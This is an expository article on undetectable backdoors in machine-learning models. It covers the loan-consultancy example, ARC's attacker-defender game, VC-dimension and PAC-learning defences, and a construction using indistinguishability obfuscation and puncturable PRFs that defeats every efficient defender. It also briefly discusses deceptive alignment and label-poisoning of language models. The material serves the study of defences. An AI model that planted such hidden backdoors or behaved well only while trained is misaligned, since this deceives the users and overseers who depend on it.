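# Indistinguishability obfuscation and backdoors that no efficient defender can catch

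## What are a backdoor, a white-box defender and an obfuscator?

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a change that alters the model's output on special inputs and leaves it the same almost everywhere else. In cryptography, program obfuscation means rewriting a program so that it behaves as before but nobody can understand its code. Work since 2022 has combined the two to show that, under certain cryptographic assumptions, some backdoors escape every efficient defender, including one who can read the complete model.

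*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) describes a bank that hires a consultancy to build a model for judging loan applications. The bank tests the model on past applications, finds it accurate and starts using it. But the consultancy has altered the model so that a slight edit to any customer's file, such as to the salary or address, secures approval regardless of the application's merits. The consultancy can then sell guaranteed approval. The example comes from *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022), which gave the first precise definitions of undetectable backdoors. In that version, a dishonest contractor tells customers to change the least significant bits of the loan amount.

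The bank's tests miss the change because they sample ordinary files. Suppose the edit writes a secret 128-bit pattern into a part of the file where an ordinary file's bits are close to random. Then an ordinary file carries the pattern with probability about 2^-128, and no archive of past applications is large enough to be likely to contain such a file.

A trigger is an input on which the backdoored function differs from the original. Definitions differ in how many triggers the attacker needs. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a group that works on the theory of AI alignment, requires only one in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024), and it need not resemble any other input. The consultancy in the loan example needs more, because it wants to serve every customer. Goldwasser and colleagues also require more. Their attacker has two algorithms.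 The first produces the altered model and a secret key. The second takes any input and the key, and returns a slightly changed input on which the altered model gives a different answer.

### What the defender can see, and when

The defender is whoever tries to find the backdoor, here the bank. A defender with black-box access can only send inputs to the model and see its answers. A defender with white-box access has the complete description of the model, which for a neural network means its architecture and all its weights. Both terms refer here to the defender's access, but much of the security literature uses them for the attacker's, as Goldwasser and colleagues warn.

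White-box access is enough to defeat a crude backdoor. Kalavasis and colleagues describe an obvious design, which checks whether the low-order bits of the input contain a password. If they do, it returns the answer the attacker has written next to the password. Otherwise, it runs the original model. A black-box defender's queries will almost never contain the password, so the defender sees an ordinary model. A white-box defender finds the password in the code that checks for it, and can then use the backdoor as freely as the attacker.

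A better backdoor has to survive that reading. The formal definition compares models from two sources, the honest training procedure and the attacker's. A backdoor is white-box undetectable if no efficient algorithm that receives a model's full description can tell which source produced it, except with a negligible advantage over guessing. (Both "efficient" and "negligible" have exact meanings, given below.) An undetectable backdoor therefore cannot noticeably reduce the model's accuracy, because an accuracy test would then separate the sources. Strange-looking code is also no evidence by itself if honest contractors deliver it too. They may have reason to, since readable weights can expose a firm's methods and parts of its training data.

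The bank can also run its check at two different times. In static detection, it examines the model before any application arrives and tries to determine whether the model contains a backdoor. In runtime detection, it waits for an application and tries to determine whether that application is a trigger. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, a post that accompanies the 2024 paper, uses the word "dynamic" for runtime detection.

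Runtime detection looks easier than static detection. A static defender may have to find a single trigger among 2^n possible n-bit inputs, while a runtime defender receives the trigger as an input whenever the attacker uses the backdoor. One reason Christiano and colleagues study runtime detection is that Goldwasser and colleagues had already shown that, for certain kinds of model, static detection can fail even with white-box access.

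Whether reading the whole model helps the defender depends on the class of models, on whether the defender works statically or at runtime, and on which computational problems are actually hard.

### Circuits in place of neural networks

Most of the theorems concern Boolean circuits. A Boolean circuit is a loop-free arrangement of AND, OR and NOT gates that computes an output from a fixed number of input bits. Its size is its number of gates. For example, the circuit a AND (b OR c) has three input bits and size two.

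Circuits can stand in for neural networks because a computer already evaluates a network by operations on bits. It stores each weight to finite precision, and a small circuit can add or multiply two such numbers. Kalavasis and colleagues also show how to convert circuits to networks, with a small rounding error. ARC describes circuits as "essentially as expressive" as neural networks. Many of the definitions allow only a single output bit, which loses little because one can read a longer output one bit at a time.

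Circuits up to a given size can compute every function that a network of comparable size can, but also many that no ordinary training run would produce. A theorem that some circuits hide backdoors is therefore a worst-case result, and may not apply to networks produced by ordinary training.

### Efficient algorithms and negligible chances

Cryptographers define efficiency and security in terms of a security parameter, usually written λ, which sets the length of the secret keys. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows at most as a polynomial in λ or in the length of its input. With λ = 128, an algorithm that runs in λ² steps takes 16,384 steps, while one that tries every 128-bit key takes about 3.4 × 10^38.

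A probability is negligible if, as λ grows, it eventually falls below 1/p(λ) for every polynomial p. For example, 2^-λ is negligible, but 1/λ^10 is not. This definition suits efficient algorithms because they can make only polynomially many attempts. If each attempt has a negligible chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is also negligible.

Two distributions P and Q are computationally indistinguishable if, for every efficient algorithm A,

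|Pr(A(z) = 1 when z comes from P) − Pr(A(z) = 1 when z comes from Q)| ≤ negl(λ),

where negl(λ) is some negligible function. The quantity on the left is A's advantage. Under a good encryption scheme, for instance, encryptions of the word "approve" and encryptions of the word "refuse" are computationally indistinguishable to anyone without the key. The distributions themselves may have nothing in common. A defender with unlimited time could then tell them apart perfectly, and the definition concerns only defenders who must finish in polynomial time.

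Such claims rely on one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert on average. The usual example is multiplying two large random primes. A computer can do this quickly, but nobody has published an efficient way for ordinary computers to recover the primes from the product.

A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed into a longer string that looks random, for example 128 bits into 256. At most 2^128 of the 2^256 possible strings can appear as outputs, a fraction of 2^-128, but no efficient algorithm can tell an output from a string of 256 coin flips.

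A pseudorandom function (PRF) is a keyed function whose outputs look random to any efficient observer without the key. A company could give each customer a different access code by applying a PRF, under a single secret key, to the customer's number. A customer who had seen thousands of other people's codes still couldn't predict the next one.

Any one-way function can be used to build both a pseudorandom generator and a PRF, so theorems that use these tools need no assumption for them beyond the existence of one-way functions. No one has proved that one-way functions exist, and a proof would also show that P differs from NP, which is still an open problem.

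### What an indistinguishability obfuscator promises

The formal theory of obfuscation begins with Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2010), in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, the full version of a paper first presented in 2001. Among its definitions is that of an indistinguishability obfuscator, or iO. This is an efficient randomised algorithm O that takes a circuit C and returns another circuit O(C), subject to these conditions:

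- O(C) gives the same output as C on every input.
- The size of O(C) is at most a fixed polynomial in the size of C.
- If two circuits have the same size and compute the same function, their obfuscations are computationally indistinguishable.

The last condition holds even against someone who knows both original circuits in full.

*How to Use Indistinguishability Obfuscation* (Waters and Sahai, 2013) illustrates indistinguishability obfuscation with the formulas a(b + c) and ab + ac. If multiplication means AND and addition means OR, these become the circuits a AND (b OR c) and (a AND b) OR (a AND c). Both return 1 on the same three of the eight inputs: 110, 101 and 111. The first circuit has two gates and the second has three, so the first gets an extra gate that doesn't change its output, which makes the circuits the same size. Someone then picks one of the two by a coin flip, obfuscates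 it and publishes the result. The obfuscator is secure if no efficient adversary can guess which circuit was picked with probability more than negligibly above 1/2.

An obfuscator can succeed on a function this small by publishing the table of its eight values. Both formulas have the same table, so their obfuscated versions are identical. The table is a canonical form, a representation that depends only on the function and not on how the function was written. Jain, Lin and Sahai (2022) give an example from algebra in *Indistinguishability obfuscation*. The polynomial (x + y)^16 − (x − y)^16 expands into eight terms, beginning 32x^15y + 1120x^13y^3, and publishing only the expansion hides the short formula.

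Canonical forms hide everything an obfuscator should hide, but they take too long to compute. A function of n bits has a table of 2^n rows, which for n = 300 is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Expanding a polynomial in many variables can take exponentially more steps than evaluating the formula it came from. Barak and colleagues note another inefficient method, which goes through all circuits of the same size as C in alphabetical order and outputs the first that computes the same function.

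So iO only requires what Jain and colleagues call a pseudocanonical form. The obfuscations of two equivalent circuits can differ, as long as no efficient algorithm can tell which circuit each came from. Such an obfuscator has to use randomness, because if a deterministic one gave different results for two equivalent circuits, anyone who knew both circuits could obfuscate each and check which result matched. Jain and colleagues have also constructed a candidate iO scheme from well-studied hardness assumptions.

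The existence of iO does not by itself make any problem hard. If P were equal to NP, the alphabetical search would be efficient, so iO would exist even though one-way functions would not. This is why theorems in this area usually assume one-way functions alongside iO.

### The virtual black box

Most people who hear of obfuscation expect something stronger than iO: that the obfuscated program reveals nothing one could not learn by running it. Barak and colleagues called this a "virtual black box", and Barak's survey *Hopes, fears, and software obfuscation* describes it as arguably the most natural notion of security for obfuscators. Formally, for every efficient algorithm that receives the obfuscated program and outputs a single bit, there is an efficient simulator that can only query the original program and outputs 1 with almost the same probability. If the consultancy could obfuscate its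 model to this standard, the bank would learn no more from white-box access than from black-box access.

Barak and colleagues proved that no obfuscator achieves this for all programs. Their proof uses two secret random strings, α and β, each k bits long. Program C returns β on the input α and a string of zeros on every other input. Program D takes another program as input, runs it on α, and returns 1 if the result is β and 0 otherwise.

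Someone who can only query C and D learns essentially nothing, so they can't tell C from a program Z that always returns zeros. To get anything other than zeros from C, they would have to guess α, and to get a 1 from D, they would have to supply a program that turns α into β. Someone who has the code of C can give it to D, which always returns 1. Given the code of Z instead, D returns 1 only if β happens to be all zeros, which has probability 2^-k. Obfuscating C doesn't prevent this test, because an obfuscated C still turns α into β.

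Barak and colleagues combine C and D into a single program with an extra input bit that selects between them. Circuits take more work because the obfuscated code of C may be too long to fit into D's input, a problem they solve with one-way functions. The theorem rules out a general-purpose obfuscator, but the programs used to prove it are contrived, and it leaves open the possibility that many useful programs can be hidden this well. The result holds because someone who has a program's code can give it to another program as data, as well as run it to get answers.

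### How iO can still hide a secret

The counterexample does not apply to iO, because C and Z compute different functions and iO's guarantee covers only programs that compute the same function. This looks like a severe weakness, since a secret worth keeping usually affects what the program does and so seems to fall outside the guarantee.

Indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) can hide a secret that does not affect a program's behaviour. For example, a software company might release a trial version that switches off the paid features in the menus but still contains their code. If the company deleted that code and padded the program to its original size, the result would be an equivalent program of the same size. iO guarantees that no efficient algorithm can distinguish the obfuscated versions of these two programs. An efficient algorithm that could extract anything about the paid features from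 the obfuscated trial version would distinguish them, because the stripped version contains nothing to extract.

Barak and colleagues turned this reasoning into a general comparison. Let O′ be any other obfuscator. The circuit O′(C) is equivalent to C, so if C is padded to the same size, the iO obfuscations of the two are indistinguishable. Obfuscating the padded C with iO therefore conceals as much as obfuscating O′(C) with iO, which conceals at least as much as O′(C) itself. So iO is as good as any obfuscator with outputs of similar size. The guarantee is only relative, and there are secrets no obfuscator can hide. If a program returns 1 exactly when its input is smaller than a secret number, a binary search finds the number in a few queries.

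We can build a program with a secret that does affect its behaviour by using a pseudorandom generator G, which maps seeds of λ bits to outputs of 2λ bits. Pick a secret seed s and compute t = G(s). Let L be the program that contains t and, on input x, returns 1 if G(x) = t and 0 otherwise. L returns 1 on s and any other seed that G maps to t, and 0 on all other inputs. So L is the constant zero function with a backdoor, and s is a trigger.

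If we replace t with a truly random string of 2λ bits, no efficient algorithm can detect the change, even after obfuscation. If one could, we could use it to distinguish G's outputs from random strings by building L around a given string, obfuscating it and running the algorithm on the result. A random string is an output of G with probability at most 2^-λ. Otherwise, the new program returns 0 on every input, so it is equivalent to a circuit that always returns 0, padded to the same size, and iO makes the obfuscations of the two indistinguishable. The obfuscation of L is therefore indistinguishable from the obfuscation of a program with no backdoor, although the two programs compute different functions.

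A defender with unlimited time would find s by trying all 2^λ seeds. An efficient defender can read every gate of the obfuscated circuit and still be unable to tell whether s exists, so static detection fails. But this backdoor is trivial to detect at runtime. Anyone who receives s along with the program can run the program on s, see a 1 where the original function has only zeros, and reject the input. A backdoor can withstand runtime detection only if the defender cannot work out the original function's value at the trigger.

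## What does it mean for a class of functions to be defendable?

How hard it is to work out the original function's value at a trigger depends on which functions the original could have been. If it can only be the constant zero function, the defender knows every value in advance. If it could be any function at all, its values on other inputs carry no information about its value at the trigger. In a paper published at ITCS 2025, a conference on theoretical computer science, Christiano and colleagues therefore define defence for a class of functions, using a game between an attacker and a defender.

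Take a class F of functions that read n input bits and return one bit, for example all circuits up to a certain size. The attacker knows the defender's detection algorithm in advance. The game then goes as follows:

1. The attacker chooses a probability distribution D over inputs and an original function f from F.
2. A random draw from D produces the trigger, x∗.
3. The attacker sees x∗ and chooses a backdoored function f∗ from F.
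4. A fair coin decides what the defender receives: either f with a fresh random input x from D, or f∗ with the trigger x∗.
5. The defender accepts or rejects. Accepting is right for f, and rejecting is right for f∗.

The backdoored function has to be ε-valid (ε is the Greek letter epsilon), which means that

Pr(f∗(x) ≠ f(x)) ≤ ε for x drawn from D, and f∗(x∗) ≠ f(x∗).

If f∗ breaks either condition and the coin selects it, the defender wins regardless of its answer. In the loan example, D describes the population of applications and f is the honest model. One random applicant pays the consultancy, which alters the model to reverse the decision on that application. The alteration may change the outcome for at most a fraction ε of all applications.

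The defender has white-box access to whichever function the coin selected. It also receives the input, the function's value on that input, ε, and a target failure probability δ. It can draw more random inputs from D, each labelled by the function it was given. A defender given f∗ therefore sees f's values only where the two functions agree. The input alone doesn't help either, since x and x∗ come from the same distribution.

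The class F is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if a single detection algorithm wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker, regardless of the attacker's computing power. Any defender can achieve a confidence of 1/2 by tossing a coin.

### Why the trigger is random and comes after f

If the attacker could choose the trigger, defence would in general be impossible. As ARC explains, the attacker would find two functions in the class that agree on most inputs and choose an input where they disagree as the trigger. Either function could then be the original and the other the backdoored version, and the defender would have no way to tell which was which.

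A random trigger does not solve the problem if the attacker sees it before choosing f. Christiano and colleagues show this with indicator functions, each of which returns 1 on a single n-bit string and 0 on all others. This class is about as simple as possible. Its VC dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way, is 1, because some indicator functions return 1 on a given input and others return 0, but none returns 1 on two inputs.

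Let D be uniform over all n-bit strings, and suppose the attacker learns x∗ before choosing f. It sets f to the indicator of x∗, picks another random string b, and sets f∗ to the indicator of b. The two functions differ only at x∗ and b, so f∗ is ε-valid when ε is at least 2/2^n. Whichever function the coin selects, the defender receives the indicator of one random string together with an unrelated random string. (The rare case in which b equals x∗ needs a small adjustment.) Even a defender with unlimited time can then do no better than guess. This attack removes a peculiarity that f already had at x∗ instead of adding one.

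The proper order of moves rules out this trick. The attacker has to commit to the indicator of some string a before x∗ is drawn, and x∗ will almost certainly differ from a. The attacker then has to use the indicator of x∗, because it is the only function in the class that returns 1 at x∗. The defender can reject whenever the function returns 1 on the given input, and it loses only when the random input happens to be a, which has probability 2^-n.

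ARC regards the random trigger as a simple proxy for a different asymmetry. It is interested in deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI system behaves well in training and badly once it finds clues that training is over. In that case, the system's own reasoning would determine the inputs on which it misbehaves, so a defence that succeeds because the trigger is random may not work.

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) reverses ARC's setup by having the distribution come from nature and letting the attacker pick the input. Its defender has only black-box access, though some of the methods also use correctly labelled examples from the true population. ARC's defender must work out what f would have output on the given input, which for one-bit functions is the same as deciding whether the output it sees is genuine. The defender in *Oblivious Defense*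 only needs outputs that are accurate on average and essentially the same whether or not the model contains a backdoor.

Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*, also fix the distribution and let the attacker choose inputs. They describe their definition and ARC's as "a priori incomparable". ARC's attacker is stronger because it picks the distribution but weaker because it has no control over the trigger, so a defence that works under one definition may fail under the other. VC dimension still matters under both, and Głuch and colleagues prove that learning tasks of bounded VC dimension have a defence even against attackers with unlimited computing power.

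### What an unlimited defender can achieve

Christiano and colleagues first consider a defender with no limit on its running time. Such a defender is unrealistic, but expensive algorithms sometimes have cheap approximations, which is the reason ARC gives for studying it. Write d for the VC dimension of the class. The highest confidence that any defender can reach is

max(1/2, 1 − Θ(dε)),

where Θ(dε) stands for a quantity that lies between two constant multiples of dε as d grows. The confidence therefore tends to 1 exactly when ε becomes small compared with 1/d.

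ARC notes that a neural network's VC dimension is similar to its number of parameters. Taken literally, the theorem would then protect a model with a billion parameters only against backdoors that affect far fewer than one input in a billion. This is probably too pessimistic, because networks often learn from fewer examples than VC theory predicts, which also helps a defence that relies on learning.

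No defender can do better, because the attacker can use a set S of d inputs that the class can label in every possible way. The attacker chooses one input s in S, gives each of the other d − 1 inputs probability ε, and puts the remaining probability on s. It then picks f at random so that f(s) = 0 and every labelling of the other inputs is equally likely. If the trigger falls on one of those other inputs, the attacker makes f∗ by flipping f's value there and nowhere else in S. The two functions differ with probability ε, so f∗ is ε-valid. Flipping one label leaves the labelling uniformly random, so the defender can only guess whether it has f or f∗.

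If the trigger is s, the attacker leaves the function unchanged and forfeits the round, so the defender should always accept when it receives s. The trigger is some other input with probability (d − 1)ε, and the defender loses half of those rounds, so it wins with probability at most 1 − (d − 1)ε/2. With d = 1,000 and ε = 1/1,000, this bound is 50.05%. With the same d and ε = 1/1,000,000, it is 99.95%.

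### Learning from few samples and taking a vote

When ε is small enough, the defender can win by predicting f's value at the given input from the function's values at other inputs. It rejects if the prediction differs from the value it observes at the given input.

The predictor comes from a 1994 paper by Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth, and *The One-Inclusion Graph Algorithm is not Always Optimal* (Aden-Ali, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2022) describes how it works. Given m − 1 labelled examples and one unlabelled input, the algorithm lists every labelling of all m inputs that some function in the class produces. It then draws an arrow between any two labellings that differ at a single input. If the examples leave both labels open for the unlabelled input, exactly two labellings remain, joined by an arrow, and the algorithm predicts the label given by the one at the arrow's head.

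If a class has VC dimension d, we can direct the arrows so that at most d of them leave any labelling. Each arrow that leaves the true labelling corresponds to an input that the algorithm would get wrong if that input were the unlabelled one. At most d of the m inputs are of this kind, and each of the m is equally likely to be the unlabelled one, so the average error rate is at most d/m.

More examples make the predictor more accurate, but they also raise the chance of including a wrong label. The labels come from the function the defender holds, so some may be wrong if that function is f∗. The probability that f and f∗ disagree on any one example is at most ε, so a sample of m − 1 examples contains a wrong label with probability at most (m − 1)ε. Christiano and colleagues choose m just above 1/(5ε), so this probability is at most 1/5. They then draw r separate samples, make a prediction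 from each, and take a majority vote.

*On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022) had already used this method against an attacker who tampers with training data. The attacker replaces up to a fraction η of the n training examples to cause an error on one particular test input. The defence splits the data into about 7ηn groups, trains a model on each group and lets the models vote. Since the attacker can alter at most ηn examples, they can affect only about a seventh of the groups. Models trained on larger groups would be better, but there would be fewer of them, so the attacker could corrupt a larger share of the votes. Hanneke and colleagues proved that the resulting error, of order dη, is the best possible up to a constant factor.

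In the backdoor game, if a class has VC dimension 1,000 and ε is one in a million, then m is about 200,000 and the predictor's average error rate is at most 1,000/200,000, or 0.5%.

Suppose the defender holds f. All its labels are correct. It fails only if more than half of its predictions are wrong, and on average at most 0.5% are. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity reaches k times its average with probability at most 1/k, so the failure probability is at most 2d/m, or 1%.

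Suppose instead that it holds f∗. It can fail only if at least half of the predictions are wrong. This requires either that at least a quarter of the samples contain a wrong label, or that the predictor would err on at least a quarter of the samples even with every label correct. Markov's inequality bounds the probability of the second case by 4d/m, or 2%. For the first case, wrong labels should affect at most a fifth of the samples on average. Because the samples are independent, Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent trials strays from its expected value, bounds the probability that they affect at least a quarter by exp(−r/200), which is below 0.005% with 2,000 votes.

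Each case occurs half the time, so the defender fails with probability about 3d/m, or 1.5%. It uses about 400 million labelled examples. The full proof guarantees a confidence of at least 1 − 15dε, which is 98.5% for these numbers. This guarantee and the attack on the set S together place the best possible confidence between 98.5% and 99.95%.

More votes make it less likely that wrong labels decide the outcome, and they limit the damage from a single unlucky sample. This protection is useful because the predictor's guarantee holds only on average. Aden-Ali and colleagues showed that, for almost any class of practical interest, some versions of the algorithm do much worse on a few samples. But more votes would not remove the 1.5%, because if an input is so unusual that most samples of 200,000 examples give the wrong prediction for it, 2,000 votes will be wrong about it too.

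The proof also depends on the order of moves. The bound of d/m applies to a random input chosen independently of f, and x∗ meets this condition because the attacker fixed f before x∗ was drawn. An attacker who chose the trigger could look for one of the unusual inputs on which the vote fails.

Christiano and colleagues view the vote as a form of regularisation, which favours ordinary functions over contrived ones. When ε is far below 1/d, a backdoored function must be an unusual member of its class, and learning from a modest sample tends to recover a more normal function nearby. They also analyse a defender that doesn't learn from examples. It draws one function h at random from the class, with a probability that falls exponentially with the fraction of inputs on which h disagrees with the given function, and rejects if the two disagree on the given input. Replacing f by f∗ changes the probability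 of drawing any particular h by at most a constant factor, so h(x∗) is still likely to equal f(x∗). With a suitable starting distribution over the class, this defender fails with probability of order dε log(1/(dε)), which is worse than the vote by a logarithmic factor. Christiano and colleagues still think it more promising in practice, because it needs one draw instead of many rounds of training, and a defender might approximate that draw by randomly perturbing the parameters of the model it already has.

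### Defence in polynomial time

The predictor of Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth takes exponential time because it searches through ways of directing the arrows. A realistic defender needs a faster method. Christiano and colleagues call a class efficiently defendable if there is a polynomial p such that, for every δ > 0 and every positive ε below 1/p(n, 1/δ), some detection algorithm runs in time polynomial in n and 1/δ and wins with probability at least 1 − δ.

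The upper limit on ε restricts the attacker, and without it only trivial classes would be defendable. The attack on the set S works even against defenders with unlimited time. For d = 1,000, no defender can reach 99% confidence against it unless ε is at most about 2 × 10^-5, and 99.9% confidence requires an ε ten times smaller, so the limit has to depend on δ as well as n.

An inverse polynomial is small enough for an unlimited defender if each function in the class has a description of polynomial length, as Christiano and colleagues assume. A class of VC dimension d contains at least 2^d functions, so some of them need descriptions of at least d bits. The VC dimension is therefore at most polynomial in n. A defender with limited time might not do as well, but it can if, for example, the class is easy to learn.

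The standard definition of easy learning is efficient PAC ("probably approximately correct") learnability. A class is efficiently PAC learnable if a single algorithm can learn every function f in the class under every distribution D. The algorithm receives an error parameter ε, a confidence parameter δ, and random examples drawn from D and labelled by f. With probability at least 1 − δ, it outputs a hypothesis that disagrees with f on a random input from D with probability at most ε. The hypothesis must be computable in polynomial time but need not belong to the class. The algorithm's running time must be polynomial in n, 1/ε and 1/δ.

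Every efficiently PAC learnable class is efficiently defendable. The proof keeps the majority vote and replaces the slow predictor with a PAC learner:

- **Accuracy.** Set both of the learner's parameters to δ/12. The learner produces a bad hypothesis with probability at most δ/12, and a good hypothesis errs on a random input with probability at most δ/12. A prediction from correct labels is therefore wrong with probability at most δ/6.
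- **Wrong labels.** Let m be the number of examples the learner uses, which is polynomial in n and 1/δ, and choose p to be at least 5m. If ε is below 1/p, a sample contains a wrong label with probability below 1/5.
- **The vote.** The earlier bounds now hold with δ/6 in place of d/m. A defender who holds f fails with probability at most δ/3. A defender who holds f∗ fails with probability at most 2δ/3 + exp(−r/200), and slightly more than 200 log(1/δ) votes bring the exponential term below δ. The average of the two failure probabilities is then below δ.

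For a failure probability of 1%, the defender needs 922 votes. Each vote takes one run of a polynomial-time learner, so the whole defence runs in polynomial time.

The proof gives no defence for a class without an efficient learner. Defending a class doesn't always require learning it, since a defender can check polynomial-size decision trees faster than any algorithm could learn them, at least when the inputs are uniformly random. But an attacker might still hope to hide a backdoor permanently in a class that is hard to learn.

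*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) argues that an attacker who can only poison training labels cannot hide a backdoor this way. Such an attacker labels some training examples as triggers and relies on training to build the backdoor. If training succeeds, the model has learned to recognise triggers from examples. A defender with white-box access and as many labelled examples as the attacker used, including triggers, can run the same procedure and recover the rule for recognising them. If that rule is too hard to learn, training cannot install the backdoor.

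Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attack and the defender's reconstruction both succeeded when the attacker's key was a single secret position, and both stayed at chance when a uniformly random key made the rule hard to learn. The defender in these experiments had labelled triggers to learn from, which ARC's defender lacks. ARC's attacker writes f∗ directly instead of going through training, and if the class contains all polynomial-size circuits, it can use obfuscation to defeat every efficient defender.

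## How does obfuscation defeat every efficient defender?

If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscators exist, polynomial-size Boolean circuits are not efficiently defendable. Christiano and colleagues prove this with a single attack that works against every polynomial-time defender. The inputs are uniformly random n-bit strings, and the backdoored function differs from the original on exactly one of them, so ε is 2^-n. For any polynomial p, a polynomial-time defender's chance of winning stays below 1/2 + 1/p(n) once n is large enough.

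This contradicts the definition of efficient defendability. With δ = 1/4, an efficiently defendable class would have a polynomial-time defender that wins with probability at least 3/4 whenever ε is below some inverse polynomial in n. The attack uses ε = 2^-n, which is below any inverse polynomial once n is large enough. A smaller ε should help the defender, and this is the smallest possible, since a backdoor must change the function's output on at least one of the 2^n equally likely inputs. An efficient defender still does no better than chance.

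### A function whose values are hard to predict

A runtime defender wins if it can compute the original function's value at the input it receives. The attacker therefore wants an original function whose values an efficient defender cannot compute, and a pseudorandom function is the natural choice. *How to Construct Random Functions* (Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali, 1986) requires that no efficient algorithm be able to distinguish such a function's value at a new point from a random string, even after obtaining its values at other points of the algorithm's choice.

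Majority voting, which defends every efficiently learnable class, fails against a pseudorandom function (PRF). Bogdanov and Rosen, in *Pseudorandom Functions*, explain that an efficient learner for a PRF could also be used to break it. An attacker would train the learner on some of the function's values, then check its prediction of another value. One-bit predictions of a truly random function are right half the time, so a learner that does noticeably better on the PRF distinguishes it from a random function. Votes from efficient learners are therefore not noticeably better than random guesses.

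But a PRF is only secure against someone who can do no more than query its values. A white-box defender has the circuit itself, and an ordinary PRF circuit contains the key, which lets the defender compute the function at every input. The attacker needs a circuit that computes the function everywhere except at the trigger and contains no usable information about its value there. The PRF that Goldreich and colleagues built makes this possible.

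### The tree

Their construction starts from a pseudorandom generator G that doubles the length of its seed. Write G0(s) for the left half of G(s) and G1(s) for the right half. The key s sits at the root of a binary tree. Every node holds a seed, and applying G to it gives the seeds of its two children, G0 for the left child and G1 for the right. An input is a path down from the root, with 0 for left and 1 for right, and the function's value is the string at the leaf where the path ends. With three-bit inputs, for example,

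F(101) = G1(G0(G1(s))).

For 256-bit inputs the tree has 2^256 leaves, but nobody has to store them. A computer evaluates the function by following one path, which takes 256 applications of G. The theorem is about functions with a single output bit, so the attacker keeps only the first bit of the leaf.

The proof that this function looks random is a hybrid argument, which shows that two distributions are computationally indistinguishable by linking them through a series of intermediate distributions and comparing each one with the next. This works because if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the first distribution from the second with advantage above α, or the second from the third with advantage above β, then none can distinguish the first from the third with advantage above α + β.

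Each intermediate distribution replaces one more output of G in the tree with a truly random string, starting at the root. Once the root's output is random, the seeds at nodes 0 and 1 are independent random strings, so the outputs of G on those seeds can be replaced too. For 256-bit inputs, replacing every output in the tree would take about 2^256 steps, and a sum of that many negligible quantities may not be negligible. But an algorithm that makes q queries uses only q paths, each with 256 outputs of G. For 2^40 queries, 256 × 2^40 = 2^48 replacements are enough, so the advantage against the function is at most 2^48 times the advantage against G.

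### Removing one value from the key

To puncture the three-bit function at 101, delete every seed on the path to that leaf: the root and the nodes 1, 10 and 101. Keep the seeds of the nodes that branch off the path, which are 0, 11 and 100. These three seeds are the punctured key, and they still give the other seven values:

- The seed at 0 gives the values at 000, 001, 010 and 011.
- The seed at 11 gives the values at 110 and 111.
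- The seed at 100 is already a leaf, so it is the value at 100.

The value at 101 is the right half of G's output on the deleted seed at 10. The punctured key contains the left half, but the right half still looks random to someone who has the left.

For n-bit inputs, a punctured key has n seeds, one for each step of the path. With 256-bit inputs and 256-bit seeds, a 32-byte key is replaced by a punctured key of 65,536 bits, or 8 kilobytes.

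*Constrained Pseudorandom Functions and Their Applications* (Boneh and Waters, 2013) studies keys that work on only some of a function's inputs. In the tree, the seed at an inner node is a key for all inputs that begin with that node's label. A punctured key is a bundle of such keys that covers every input but one. Two other groups proposed similar keys at about the same time.

Another hybrid argument proves that the missing value looks random. Suppose someone holds the seeds at 0, 11 and 100, together with the true value at 101.

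1. Replace the seeds at 0 and 1 with random strings. They were the two halves of G(s), and the root seed s appears nowhere else, so no efficient algorithm notices.
2. The seed at 1 is now random and appears nowhere else. Replace its children, the seeds at 10 and 11, with random strings.
3. The seed at 10 is now random and appears nowhere else. Replace its children, the seeds at 100 and 101, with random strings.

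The holder now has four independent random strings. Exchanging the one at 101 for a fresh random string doesn't change their joint distribution. Undoing the three replacements then restores the real punctured key, now paired with a random value. The argument takes six replacements in total, or 2n for n-bit inputs, which is 512 when n is 256.

This proof requires the punctured point to be fixed before anyone sees any part of the tree. Boneh and Waters call the proof straightforward for an adversary who commits to that point in advance. If the adversary can choose the point later, the standard remedy is to guess it, which weakens the guarantee by a factor of 2^n. The backdoor game avoids this problem because the trigger is a random string that does not depend on the key, so the proof can draw the trigger first.

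A punctured key reveals which point is missing. Flipping the last bit of each label in 0, 11 and 100 gives 1, 10 and 101, the path to the missing leaf. A defender who could read the key would compare the missing point with its input and reject if they matched. The attacker uses obfuscation to hide the missing point, although ARC suggests that a private puncturable PRF, whose punctured key hides that point by itself, might also be enough.

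### The three circuits

Let C_K be a circuit that computes the PRF with key K and returns one bit. The attack follows the order of moves in the game:

1. The attacker sets D to the uniform distribution, picks K at random, and commits to f, an obfuscation of C_K.
2. A random draw produces the trigger x∗.
3. The attacker computes the true value b = C_K(x∗) and punctures K at x∗. It then writes a circuit that returns 1 − b on x∗ and uses the punctured key on every other input. The backdoored function f∗ is an obfuscation of this circuit.

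The proof also uses a third circuit, f′, which the attacker never releases. It is built like f∗ but has the correct value written in.

| Circuit | Contents before obfuscation | Output at x∗ | Output elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| f | the full key | b | C_K(x) |
| f′ | the punctured key and the bit b | b | C_K(x) |
| f∗ | the punctured key and the bit 1 − b | 1 − b | C_K(x) |

If the trigger is 101 and the leaf at 101 begins with a 0, then f and f′ return 0 on 101, but f∗ returns 1. All three circuits agree on the other seven inputs. In general, f∗ differs from f only at x∗, which has probability 2^-n, so f∗ is ε-valid for ε = 2^-n.

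Indistinguishability obfuscation only protects circuits of equal size, and C_K is smaller than the other two, which contain n seeds instead of one, plus gates that compare the input with x∗. The attacker pads C_K with idle gates before obfuscating it. It doesn't know the trigger yet, but it can work out the necessary size from n alone, because the location of the hole need not affect the size of the circuit. Christiano and colleagues leave the padding implicit.

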